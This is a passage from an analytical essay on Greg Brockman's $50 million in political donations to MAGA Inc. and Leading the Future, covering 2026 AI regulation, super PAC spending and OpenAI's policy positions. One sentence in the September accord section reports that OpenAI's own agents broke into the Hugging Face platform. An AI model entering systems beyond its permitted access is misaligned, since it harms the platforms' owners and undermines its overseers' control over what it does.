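From spring 2026 the administration became a less reliable ally of the AI companies. In May it planned an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models for up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, but he then postponed it. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, according to heise online's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*.

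This is the clearest case of wealthy technology leaders changing a presidential decision, and Brockman does not seem to have been one of them. *Three Calls* reports that three people, including Zuckerberg and Musk, intervened between the invitations and the cancellation. Fortune also credits Sacks and the Silicon Valley part of Trump's coalition. The episode is good evidence that access to this president can be valuable, which makes a wish for access more believable as a motive for giving.

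In June, Trump signed a revised order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the May draft. Officials then went further than the order. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which it initially did. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the result is a licensing system in practice.

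Nine months after Brockman's gift, OpenAI could not release its newest model as it wished. In *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, Combs (2026) reported growing criticism of the limits. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) cited Politico in writing that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. The crackdown was most likely a response to the technology itself. Platformer reports that a new frontier model led officials to reconsider their view that the dangers were exaggerated.

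Critics can reply that OpenAI was treated more leniently than Anthropic, which received an order rather than a request. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the libertarian institute, who said that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" and worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a system of intervening company by company, with few published standards. Under such a system, a company has good reason to want the president's goodwill, even if all it gets is gentler treatment than its rivals.

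That is the best version of the favour-seeking argument after June 2026, but it is hard to test. Anthropic's models had caused particular alarm because of their hacking ability, which could explain the difference even if the donations had no effect. And if critics treat a favourable decision as a return on the donation, and an unfavourable one as milder than it would otherwise have been, no outcome could disprove their argument.

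The August framework offers a slightly better test because its rules treated companies differently. It exempted American companies' open models, which anyone can download and run. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Musk's SpaceX might escape it. OpenAI delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework.

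The framework's burden does not closely match the donations in Public Citizen's tally. Musk had given the most, and his company might escape. But Google and Meta had the same total, $23 million, and the framework was likely to cover only Google. Nvidia, which makes open models, benefited from the exemption with a total of just $1 million. The Brockmans had given $25 million, and OpenAI was among the three companies most affected. With so few companies this proves little, but a simple exchange of donations for lighter rules would have produced a different list of affected companies.

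#### The September accord

The lunch of 29 September produced a voluntary accord, which Brockman and five other technology executives signed. They promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. The second promise was relevant to OpenAI, which had already disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

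Dayen calls the agreement toothless because it relies on companies' internal controls and gives the government and the public no role. It was clearly less burdensome for OpenAI than a binding law, and might reduce pressure on Congress to pass one, though it did commit the company to some extra work. Dayen reports that Zuckerberg substantially devised the accord, with Huang as his main helper. Brockman's signature shows that he was present and acceptable to both sides, but others apparently devised the terms, and one of them had given a small fraction of what Brockman had.

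### What research finds that donations buy

This chronology fits fairly well with decades of political science research on donations. Donations help people get a hearing, but it is much less certain whether the money changes what officials then decide.

The best evidence on access is a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. David Broockman is a political scientist and a different person from Greg Brockman. The researchers worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given to campaigns. The organisation randomly chose whether to describe them to each office as local donors or only as local constituents. Since the people and the request were the same, any difference in response came from describing them as donors.

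The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to attend in 12.5% of the offices told about donors (about 8 of 64) and 2.4% of the others (3 of 127). When the researchers counted other senior staff as well, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%, so donors were more than three times as likely to get someone senior. These percentages rest on small numbers of meetings, and most donors still met only junior staff. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed a position afterwards.

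The standard review of whether contributions affect politicians' decisions is Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* It covers nearly 40 studies of whether contributions from political action committees affected votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Much of the apparent influence disappears once researchers account for donors giving to politicians who already agree with them.

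The paper also examines why, if contributions buy policy, companies give so little compared with what government decisions are worth to them. It argues that most giving is closer to consumption, in that people donate because they enjoy taking part in politics or care about the result. The Brockmans' gift fits that explanation, since it was a small share of their fortune.

Neither work measures what $25 million to a president's super PAC buys. The older studies mostly concern committees that could give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, and they examine recorded votes, where party and public scrutiny leave a donor little influence. A president can help a company through a contract, an exemption or a phone call that nobody records. One person makes the decision, and Trump is unusually open about rewarding supporters. The effect could well be larger here than in Congress, and the May reversal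 is a reason to think so, though Brockman had no known part in it.

#### Why rich people give

Research on motives supports both sides. Gordon, Hafer and Landa (2007), in *Consumption or Investment?*, compared political giving by executives whose pay depended heavily on their company's performance with giving by executives whose pay did not. If giving only expressed personal beliefs, pay structure should make no difference. They found that executives whose pay depended more on the company's results were more likely to give and gave more. Brockman has a far larger stake in OpenAI's success than an ordinary executive has in an employer's.

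*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) gives a reason to take Brockman's beliefs seriously. It reports a survey of more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies, along with political donors and members of the public. The technology leaders mostly supported higher taxes on the rich, social programmes and liberal positions on social questions, as Democrats do, but they were much more conservative than other Democrats on regulation. A survey of university students found a similar outlook among those studying computer science, who had no company to protect yet. Dislike of regulation therefore seems to be partly an outlook that people bring into the industry.

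Brockman, a former Clinton donor, fits this profile well. The survey makes it quite believable that he sincerely opposes heavy AI regulation. It would have predicted a gift to something like LTF, but not $25 million for MAGA Inc., because most of the founders surveyed disagreed with Trump on nearly everything else. Something beyond the usual views of his profession has to explain that gift, and a wish for access to the president is an obvious candidate.

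### How belief and a wish for access fit together

Someone who believes that AI will transform the world, and that OpenAI is trying to make this go well, has good reason to want the president to listen to OpenAI. To them, helping the company and helping humanity feel like the same project. Brockman came close to this view in his New Year's Eve post, when he praised dialogue between government and the industry. He thinks this dialogue is good for the country, and it also gives the industry access to the government.

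His fellow donors to LTF have been more open about how much access matters to them. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Masnick (2026) discusses a 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz explained their support for Trump. They complained about Biden's technology policies. They also complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Masnick concludes that they wanted access and power all along. That conclusion goes too far even for Andreessen and Horowitz, since people often want meetings because they care about the policy, and the podcast gives no evidence about Brockman's reasons.

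Separating the motives requires cases where what helps AI in general doesn't help OpenAI. The August exemption for open models is one. It spares their developers a government review and helps AI spread, which a believer in growth should like, but it leaves OpenAI with a burden that some competitors avoid. If Brockman privately supported the exemption, that would be strong evidence for his account. If he used his access to ask for the same relief for OpenAI, or for tighter rules on open models, the critics would seem right, although he could still argue that open models need review for safety reasons.

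Records of what he asked for would therefore be more useful than further lists of dinners and donations. Messages with officials, notes of meetings or sworn testimony could show whether he raised OpenAI's contracts and release dates or argued for policies that would also help its rivals. The timing and recipients of his donations would help too. When the government starts restricting his company, as it did in June 2026, a donor seeking favour has more reason to give again, while a donor who supported the administration for its AI policy has less, because that policy has changed. A donor seeking favour also has little reason to support politicians who can do nothing for his company.

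## Does the money follow one issue or one party?

Brockman says he and his wife are single-issue donors who support politicians of any party if they favour AI. If so, the politicians who benefited from the couple's money should have similar views on AI. Leading the Future's spending fits this pattern reasonably well. MAGA Inc.'s doesn't, because it went to helping Republicans, with no sign that their views on AI mattered. MAGA Inc. also funded a group that attacked Democrats for being too friendly to data centres.

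### What MAGA Inc. did with its money

MAGA Inc. spent very little on elections until late summer 2026. In early September it bought $10 million of advertising in the Texas Senate race, its first significant spending in a major general election contest, according to Fortune's *MAGA Inc. to spend $10 million in Texas Senate race* (2026). By 23 November it had spent $471.2 million since the start of the year and had only $3.5 million left, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed on 3 December.

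MAGA Inc. raised $449.4 million in the 2025–26 election cycle up to 14 October, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, which compiles FEC data. The December filing adds $9.9 million, for a total of about $459 million. Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*, says the group spent $471 million over the whole cycle, but in the filing that figure covers only 2026. MAGA Inc. spent about another $8 million in 2025.

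The party split is easiest to see in MAGA Inc.'s independent expenditures, because each one has to name a candidate. PaidForPolitics counts $44.1 million of them, with $34.5 million spent opposing candidates who were all Democrats and $9.6 million supporting candidates who were all Republicans. The filing supports the total, since it lists $42.4 million for 2026 and the remaining $1.7 million matches what MAGA Inc. spent on the Tennessee special election the year before.

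Eighty-five percent of this money went to Texas. MAGA Inc. spent $30.1 million opposing James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race, and $7.5 million supporting his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton.

Independent expenditures were less than a tenth of MAGA Inc.'s spending, though. The filing lists another $428.8 million as "other disbursements", and most of that went to two new groups allied with Trump. Greenwood reports that No Going Back PAC, formed in September, received $265 million, and Safety & Affordability PAC about $61.5 million. MAGA Inc. also gave $1.45 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, which supports House Republicans, and $1 million to the political arm of the Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative House members. In the second half of October it paid $31 million to a digital advertising firm to promote Republican candidates. It spent smaller sums on polling,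 field work and text messages.

The spending that reporters have traced through the new groups was just as partisan. Raw Story's *Cryptic group dumps mystery cash on flailing GOP races* (2026) reports that No Going Back's first $25.8 million of advertising reservations supported Republicans in six Senate races and one House race. Political Wire's *MAGA Inc. Plots Final Midterm Money Moves* (2026) quotes an October Politico report that MAGA Inc. was concentrating on Senate seats to save the Republican majority. Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026) quotes Trump writing on 20 October that he was spending the money "on behalf of the Republican Party".

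This late spending weakens one argument for the favour-seeking explanation. While MAGA Inc. was hoarding its money, critics could say that a gift to it did nothing but please the president. It then paid for one of the largest campaigns of the midterms. But the Brockmans gave a year before that campaign began, when MAGA Inc. had announced no plan for the money beyond supporting Trump, so they could not have chosen it for the races it would enter.

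### How much of this the Brockmans paid for

The Brockmans' $25 million was about 5.6% of the $449.4 million MAGA Inc. had raised by mid-October. If every dollar given to MAGA Inc. paid for an equal share of everything it bought, the couple paid for about $1.7 million of the $30.1 million campaign against Talarico. With the later total of $459 million, their share falls to 5.4% and the amount to $1.6 million. By the same method, they account for about $14 million of the money sent to No Going Back.

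The equal-share assumption is only an accounting rule, because money is interchangeable and nobody can trace the couple's dollars to a particular advertisement. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the gift. MAGA Inc. finished with $3.5 million, so if it had received $25 million less, it would have had to cut at least $21 million of spending or find another donor. Its managers would presumably have cut whatever they thought least useful, which may not have been the Texas spending but would almost certainly have been meant to help Republicans.

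### Did AI figure in the advertising?

MAGA Inc. does not seem to have chosen races because of AI, and AI was not a main subject of the early advertisements. Outside Texas, the Trump operation ran its advertising through No Going Back. In *How Trump is spending his $400 million war chest*, Legum (2026) suggests that it did so because advertisements paid for directly by MAGA Inc. must carry its unpopular name. Legum examined several of No Going Back's first television spots. One accused Chris Pappas of New Hampshire of voting against money for rural hospitals, another accused Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia of raising taxes, and a third blamed Roy Cooper of North Carolina for releasing criminals early. Legum argues that all three claims are false.

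The advertising that did mention AI was critical of it. No Going Back sent voters in North Carolina a mailer that accused Jamie Ager, a Democratic candidate for the House, of being "open to large AI data centers". It also ran a television advertisement in Colorado accusing another Democrat, Jessica Killin, of profiting from companies that push for data centres. Raw Story's *Trump operatives caught torching his ‘Golden Goose’ in misleading attack mailer* (2026) describes both, citing reports by Popular Information and the Colorado Sun. Ager had in fact supported a one-year pause on building data centres, and Killin's campaign said she supported a moratorium on a proposed facility in her area.

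The attacks contradicted Trump, who had called data centres a "Golden Goose" and said that communities rejecting them would be poor. Both parties still spent millions of dollars on campaign advertisements against data centres, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

Transformer lists $2.51 million of spending by LTF's data-centre arm, Building the Future, all of it supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. MAGA Inc. also spent $828,000 supporting Graham. So the Brockmans helped to fund a network that promoted a supporter of data centres in South Carolina, as well as attacks on politicians in two other states for supposedly supporting data centres.

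Brockman told WIRED that he wanted to help politicians who take a risk by supporting AI. Attacks like these increase that risk by showing candidates in both parties that being seen as friendly to data centres can lose them votes. That may not matter much to a single-issue donor if Republicans in Congress follow Trump on AI once they are elected. The attacks are still a good example of what can happen when a donor with one cause gives to a committee with another, though the amounts were probably small and nothing suggests that Brockman knew about the attacks in advance.

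### How LTF divided its money

LTF spent $37.6 million in 50 federal races, according to Citation Needed. Its spending looks very different from MAGA Inc.'s.

| Independent expenditures | MAGA Inc. | LTF network |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $9.6 million | $18.8 million |
| Supporting Democrats | None | $10.6 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $34.5 million | $8.2 million |
| Opposing Republicans | None | None |
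| Total | $44.1 million | $37.6 million |
| Source | PaidForPolitics | Citation Needed |

LTF set out to treat the parties equally. Transformer shows that it sent $5 million each to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm, in December 2025 and again in February 2026. The two sides also spent almost the same amount, with $18.7 million from Think Big and a combined $18.8 million from American Mission and Building the Future on the Republican side.

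The budgets were equal, but Democrats got less help because Think Big spent $8.2 million of its money against one Democrat, Alex Bores. Of the $29.4 million the network spent supporting candidates, 64% went to Republicans. Much of that difference comes from the $5.2 million spent on Graham, without which the Republican share is 56%. Five of the seven candidates who received the most support were Democrats, including Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois and Ritchie Torres in New York.

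#### What LTF wants from a candidate

The main policy test seems to be whether a candidate would support a single national rule on AI. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), LTF's co-leader Josh Vlasto called for a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI." CNBC found that LTF and its main rival, the Anthropic-backed network Public First, have more in common than their fights suggest. Both want some guardrails, and they share some positions on protecting children online. They disagree most about whether and when a federal law should override state laws.

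Federal preemption of state AI laws has more support among Republicans than Democrats. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override these laws, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that doing so would be "the foundation of anything we do". Many Democrats are more willing to keep state laws, or to treat a federal standard as a minimum that states can exceed. A group that chose candidates only by their position on preemption would therefore probably support more Republicans than Democrats, even if it did not care which party won. LTF's moderate tilt toward Republicans is about what one would expect from such a group.

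It is harder to explain why LTF opposed no Republicans. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws, which shows that not all Republicans put preemption first, though some senators may have objected only to that version of the ban. A June tally by Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, does list $40,000 in LTF spending against Briscoe Cain, a Republican in a Texas House race where LTF was supporting Alexandra Mealer. Even if that figure is right, it is about 0.5 per cent of what LTF spent against Bores. LTF's spending doesn't show whether it found no Republican as threatening as Bores or was unwilling to anger the party that controlled the government.

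#### Where LTF competed

LTF's choice of races is better evidence that it was not working for a party. A partisan group spends where control of Congress is at stake. LTF spent most heavily in primaries, where candidates of the same party compete, and then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED reporting cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A week before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs, including Public First, had gone to contested general election races.

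Spending on a candidate who is almost certain to win does little for the party, but it makes sense for a group that wants a friendly relationship with future members of Congress of either party. The large exception is South Carolina, where Graham was in a competitive Senate race and LTF's money helped the Republican Party as directly as MAGA Inc.'s did.

Sledge found that LTF had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The arrangement makes it hard to tell which firms LTF paid, but it should not affect the party figures, because independent expenditure reports still have to name the candidate.

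### The campaign against Alex Bores

LTF's largest single effort was against Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th House district, in Manhattan. LTF spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him by Stan's count, or about $13 million if one subtracts LTF's spending from Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

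Bores had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Starting on 1 January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to reduce the reporting requirements and penalties, which made the law weaker than the version Bores had promoted and closer to California's.

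Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act as signed, and Vlasto cited that support in denying that the group opposes state laws in general. CNBC attributes the campaign against Bores largely to his support for the more aggressive version of the bill.

The defence is more coherent than it first appears. A group that wants one set of rules for the whole country can accept a New York law that resembles California's, since companies can follow much the same rules in both places. LTF was trying to defeat Bores to keep him out of Congress, not to repeal the New York law. In Congress, he could have worked for a strict national law, or against one that overrides state laws.

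But the defence also shows that LTF was willing to spend $8 million on a small disagreement. Bores and LTF both support New York's current law but differ on how much further it should have gone. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the money did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. Sledge describes the model LTF took from the cryptocurrency industry as building a large fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome rules and rewarding allies in both parties.

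On the question of party, LTF's campaign against Bores supports Brockman's explanation. The district is so Democratic that no Republican could benefit from Bores's defeat, and LTF targeted him over AI regulation. Voters may not have recognised that issue, though. Cooper (2026) argues in *Tracking the Flood of AI Political Spending* that groups promoting an unpopular industry avoid mentioning it and attack their opponents on unrelated subjects.

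### Does a gift to MAGA Inc. support everything Trump does?

Critics object that a gift to MAGA Inc. supports Trump's whole programme and not only his AI policy. Trump has strengthened this objection by saying that he decides how MAGA Inc. spends its money. "This is my money that I control," he told reporters in 2026, according to a complaint to the FEC by Campaign Legal Center (2026). The group argues that such control is illegal because federal officeholders may not direct money raised outside the normal contribution limits. If Trump's description is accurate, donors to MAGA Inc. gave him money to use as he liked in elections.

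WIRED's follow-up question to Brockman was about such a case. On 7 January 2026, an officer from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Federal agents killed a second person there, Alex Pretti, on 24 January. Gizmodo describes the agents as part of a campaign by Trump against immigrant communities. In his reply, Brockman talked about AI as a uniting technology and did not address the killings.

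The gift is only indirectly connected to the killings. MAGA Inc. does not pay for ICE, which gets its money from Congress, and Brockman gave four months before the first shooting. His gift strengthened a president who had made mass deportation a central promise, and the president's allies in Congress, who could fund it. The question was fair because Brockman had justified the gift by its benefits to humanity, and someone who does that should be willing to discuss its harms too.

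#### The single-issue donor's reply

A defender of Brockman can reply that a single-issue donor has to support whoever holds power. Trump decides federal AI policy until January 2029, and someone who thinks AI matters more than anything else cannot wait for a president they also agree with on immigration. Every political gift involves this kind of compromise. When Brockman gave to Clinton in 2016, his money supported her whole programme, but few people would have held him responsible for all of it.

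This is a good reply to the claim that Brockman must agree with Trump on immigration, but it does less to explain why he gave to MAGA Inc., because he had alternatives. He could have put the whole $50 million into LTF, which chooses candidates by their views on AI, or funded policy research or advertising for particular AI bills. All of these would have served the issue with less effect on immigration policy. Unlike them, MAGA Inc. offered a connection with Trump himself. A donor who thinks Trump's goodwill is decisive for AI might reasonably pay extra for it, but then the gift is partly a bid for access.

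Brockman's record also counts against the idea that such a donor supports whoever is in power. Joe Biden controlled federal AI policy from 2021 until January 2025, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and Biden's executive order on AI, but Brockman made no comparable gift to support him. He may have thought Biden's policies were bad for AI, or become interested in politics only when public opinion began to turn. Either would fit a narrower rule of supporting whoever is in power *and* agrees with him about AI. That is still a single-issue rule, but Trump is the only president who has benefited from it on this scale.

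### Purpose and effect

Much of the disagreement about the gifts comes from treating what Brockman wanted them to achieve as the same thing as their effect, which may include results he did not want. His statements are about his purpose, while the records of MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future are evidence about the effect. Those records can show a partisan effect even if he had no partisan purpose.

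The equal-share method gives a rough measure of how partisan the Brockmans' combined giving was. They supplied about 31% of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed says the LTF network raised, so their share of its spending was about $5.8 million supporting Republicans, $3.3 million supporting Democrats and $2.5 million opposing Bores. Almost all of the $25 million they gave to MAGA Inc. went to helping Republicans. In total, about $31 million of their money supported Republicans and about $3 million supported Democrats, a ratio of roughly nine to one. This leaves out money that LTF did not spend on candidates, but no plausible use of that money would bring the two sides close to balance.

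The effect on who holds office was much smaller. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most of the candidates MAGA Inc. tried hardest to help were defeated. If the gift changed anything important, it probably did so through Trump's attitude to the industry rather than the elections.

None of this shows what Brockman wanted. A loyal Republican could have given in the same nine-to-one ratio, and so could a donor who cared only about AI and thought that Trump mattered more to it than anyone else. The stronger criticism is about the effects he could foresee. In September 2025 anyone could see that MAGA Inc. would help Trump and his party on every subject, even if nobody could have predicted the deaths in Minneapolis or a mailer about data centres in North Carolina. Brockman could accept helping them on other subjects as a consequence of his gift without wanting it. He could have told WIRED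 that he disliked the administration's immigration policy but thought AI was important enough to support Trump anyway. A single-issue donor has to give that answer, even though it would have been controversial.

Any gifts the Brockmans make under the new Congress will test the single-issue claim better than their 2025 gifts did. Greenwood reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and a large House majority from January 2027. Congress would have to pass any lasting national framework for AI, so a donor who follows the issue now has a strong reason to support Democrats who favour AI. If the Brockmans make large gifts again and give only to Republicans, it will be hard to keep believing that party plays no part in their giving.

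## Is the giving personal, or does it act for OpenAI?

The $50 million was the Brockmans' own money, and nothing on the public record shows that OpenAI decided to give it. But Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, advised on setting up LTF, and OpenAI and LTF wanted similar things from government when the couple donated. The gift to LTF was therefore less separate from the company than the word "personal" implies.

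OpenAI gave its fullest account on 1 June 2026, when it wrote that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political action committee. It described the Brockmans' involvement with Leading the Future as personal, and said that it does not direct the group's activities "or have visibility into their operations". It added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

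The statement followed a dispute over SB 315, an Illinois bill on AI safety. On 28 May, LTF's advocacy group, Build American AI, said it supported the bill but criticised its requirement for independent audits. Gizmodo reports that when people claimed OpenAI was funding LTF, Brockman replied that day that the money came from him and his wife. Employees were also pressing the company to explain the connection. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for them on 1 June.

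People who argue about whether the giving was personal often mean different things. A gift could count as OpenAI's because the company funded it, decided on it or benefits from it, or because the public holds the company responsible. OpenAI's statement is mostly about the first two, while its critics say more about the last two.

### Whose money it was

Each spouse gave in their own name, and LTF's filing for 2025 lists no payment from OpenAI. The known donors also account for all the money that Citation Needed lists for LTF, so that total cannot include a large gift from the company.

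Other OpenAI executives gave far less. Gizmodo reports that Altman's largest contributions in 2025 were $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to the campaign of Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman. If OpenAI had organised its leaders' donations, more of them would probably have supported LTF.

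Campaign Legal Center nevertheless names both OpenAI and Brockman among the donors to the industry's super PACs and nonprofits. OpenAI's statement rules out a company gift to a super PAC but does not mention nonprofits, which can take company money without naming the source.

Build American AI is one of those nonprofits. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, wrote in a text message on 3 May 2026 that four separate entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes the message along with two denials. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for LTF, said that neither LTF nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

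Leamer ought to know who pays for his group, but he may have been speaking imprecisely. He later explained that the donors deal with LTF's leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, and that LTF funds his organisation, so he may never have dealt with OpenAI. His count of four matches the backers that Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* names: Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Lonsdale and Perplexity. If Leamer had those four in mind, "OpenAI" was his shorthand for Brockman. That would clear the company of paying, but it would mean that a senior figure in the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

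The denial about the Brockmans does not rule out indirect funding. NOTUS reports that LTF gave money to Build American AI in 2025, when the couple supplied about half of LTF's contributions, so their money very probably helped pay for the advocacy group even if they never gave to it directly.

### Who made the decisions

Lehane's part in starting LTF is the main reason to doubt that OpenAI stayed out of it. OpenAI accepts that he gave advice when the super PAC was starting up, but says he is not involved now. The Wall Street Journal reported that he joined early conversations about founding it, according to Gizmodo. Transformer adds that he was among those who advised on creating LTF, its two partisan super PACs and Build American AI. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending, but only "in a very general way".

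Other claims about him are less certain. Transformer writes that people in AI policy circles think he picked Vlasto to co-lead LTF, and that neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the two men had worked together on Fairshake, according to The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the political power of technology companies. That group also calls LTF Lehane's "brainchild", but the public evidence shows only that he was an adviser at the start.

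OpenAI's wording allows for all of this. It wrote in the present tense that it does not direct LTF, which could be true even if Lehane helped to design the group in 2025. It also said that employees may advise political organisations in a personal capacity. If Lehane's advice was personal, an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company had not provided LTF with "funding or any support" could be accurate. But Lehane handles OpenAI's relations with governments, and helping to set up a political group for the AI industry is very close to that job. This makes his personal and company roles much harder to separate than those of an engineer who advises a candidate at weekends.

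The decision to fund LTF is separate from decisions about how it spends the money. Leamer told Transformer that "the corporate funders all have a say", while Hunt said that Moffatt and Vlasto make every decision themselves. Brockman has said that he disagrees with some of the spending, so he evidently does not control it, but he may have some influence. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes a June message in which he told colleagues he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship". He could have meant changing how LTF behaves, or only limiting the damage to OpenAI. If he does discuss LTF's plans with its leaders, OpenAI can say it has no visibility into the group only if it doesn't count what its own president knows.

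The case that OpenAI was involved is weaker for the MAGA Inc. gift. Lehane's general advice to Brockman may have covered that gift too, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI helped set up the committee or plan its work.

### Whose interests it serves

A gift can help a company even if the company had no part in it. MAGA Inc. has no policy programme to compare with OpenAI's, but Leading the Future does. By autumn 2026, Leading the Future agreed with OpenAI on some questions but not others.

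| Issue | OpenAI | LTF and Build American AI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre limits | Opposes moratoriums | Oppose moratoriums | Close |
| Federal preemption | Wants it in exchange for mandatory federal safety rules | Want it, with light regulation | On the aim, less on the terms |
| State safety laws | Supports several and has asked for more | Have endorsed two, but object to a patchwork of state rules | Partial and recent |
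| Independent audits | Supports mandatory audits | Build American AI criticised the Illinois requirement | Little |

#### Data centres

Yildirim reports that LTF has campaigned against candidates who want moratoriums on building data centres. OpenAI is one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to develop standards for data centres with local politicians and to prevent moratoriums in states such as Texas, Georgia and Ohio. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lehane compared backing a moratorium to the 2002 vote for the Iraq war in a November 2026 memo, presumably meaning that politicians would regret it.

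OpenAI has a direct commercial interest here because it needs enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. OpenAI (2025) warned in an October filing that limits on American power generation threatened AI development, noting that China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. LTF's work on this issue helps OpenAI whether or not anyone at the company asked for it.

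#### Preemption and state laws

LTF and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for federal preemption of state AI laws. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Moffatt and Vlasto favour rapid development and light regulation.

OpenAI also wants Congress to override state safety laws for the most capable AI models, but it offers more in return. Its June 2026 blueprint would require developers to test for severe risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and accept outside audits, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It would also protect whistleblowers and give companies no blanket exemption from liability. These requirements may be hard to carry out. A commentary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important ones depend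 on earlier steps that the blueprint leaves out.

Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to keep passing laws. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls this "reverse federalism". States would adopt similar safeguards, which would become a national baseline in practice, and Congress would then write that baseline into federal law. He lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the measures OpenAI has supported. He also endorses four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53.

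Leading the Future (LTF) has become more supportive of state AI laws. It endorsed the RAISE Act, and Build American AI endorsed SB 315. But Transformer reports that LTF continued to fund candidates who oppose strict AI rules.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's support for state laws does not really conflict with the super PAC's campaign to override them, because what matters to the industry is who writes the rules. This is plausible for OpenAI, which can help shape a state bill and then offer it to Congress as a model. It fits LTF less well, since LTF's largest campaign was against Bores, who sponsored one of the laws OpenAI now recommends as a model.

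#### Independent audits

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Build American AI warned that such audits could become "politicized or ineffective" if bureaucracies without enough AI expertise ran them. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. On 15 September Lehane also backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. That was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Yildirim reports that OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills that would require audits.

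OpenAI and Build American AI both worry about who would do the auditing. Lehane says OpenAI would prefer Congress to require the assessments, so that standards for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information are consistent. But he supports California bills that would start setting standards now, while Build American AI objected to the Illinois requirement partly because of this problem.

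#### What has changed since the gift

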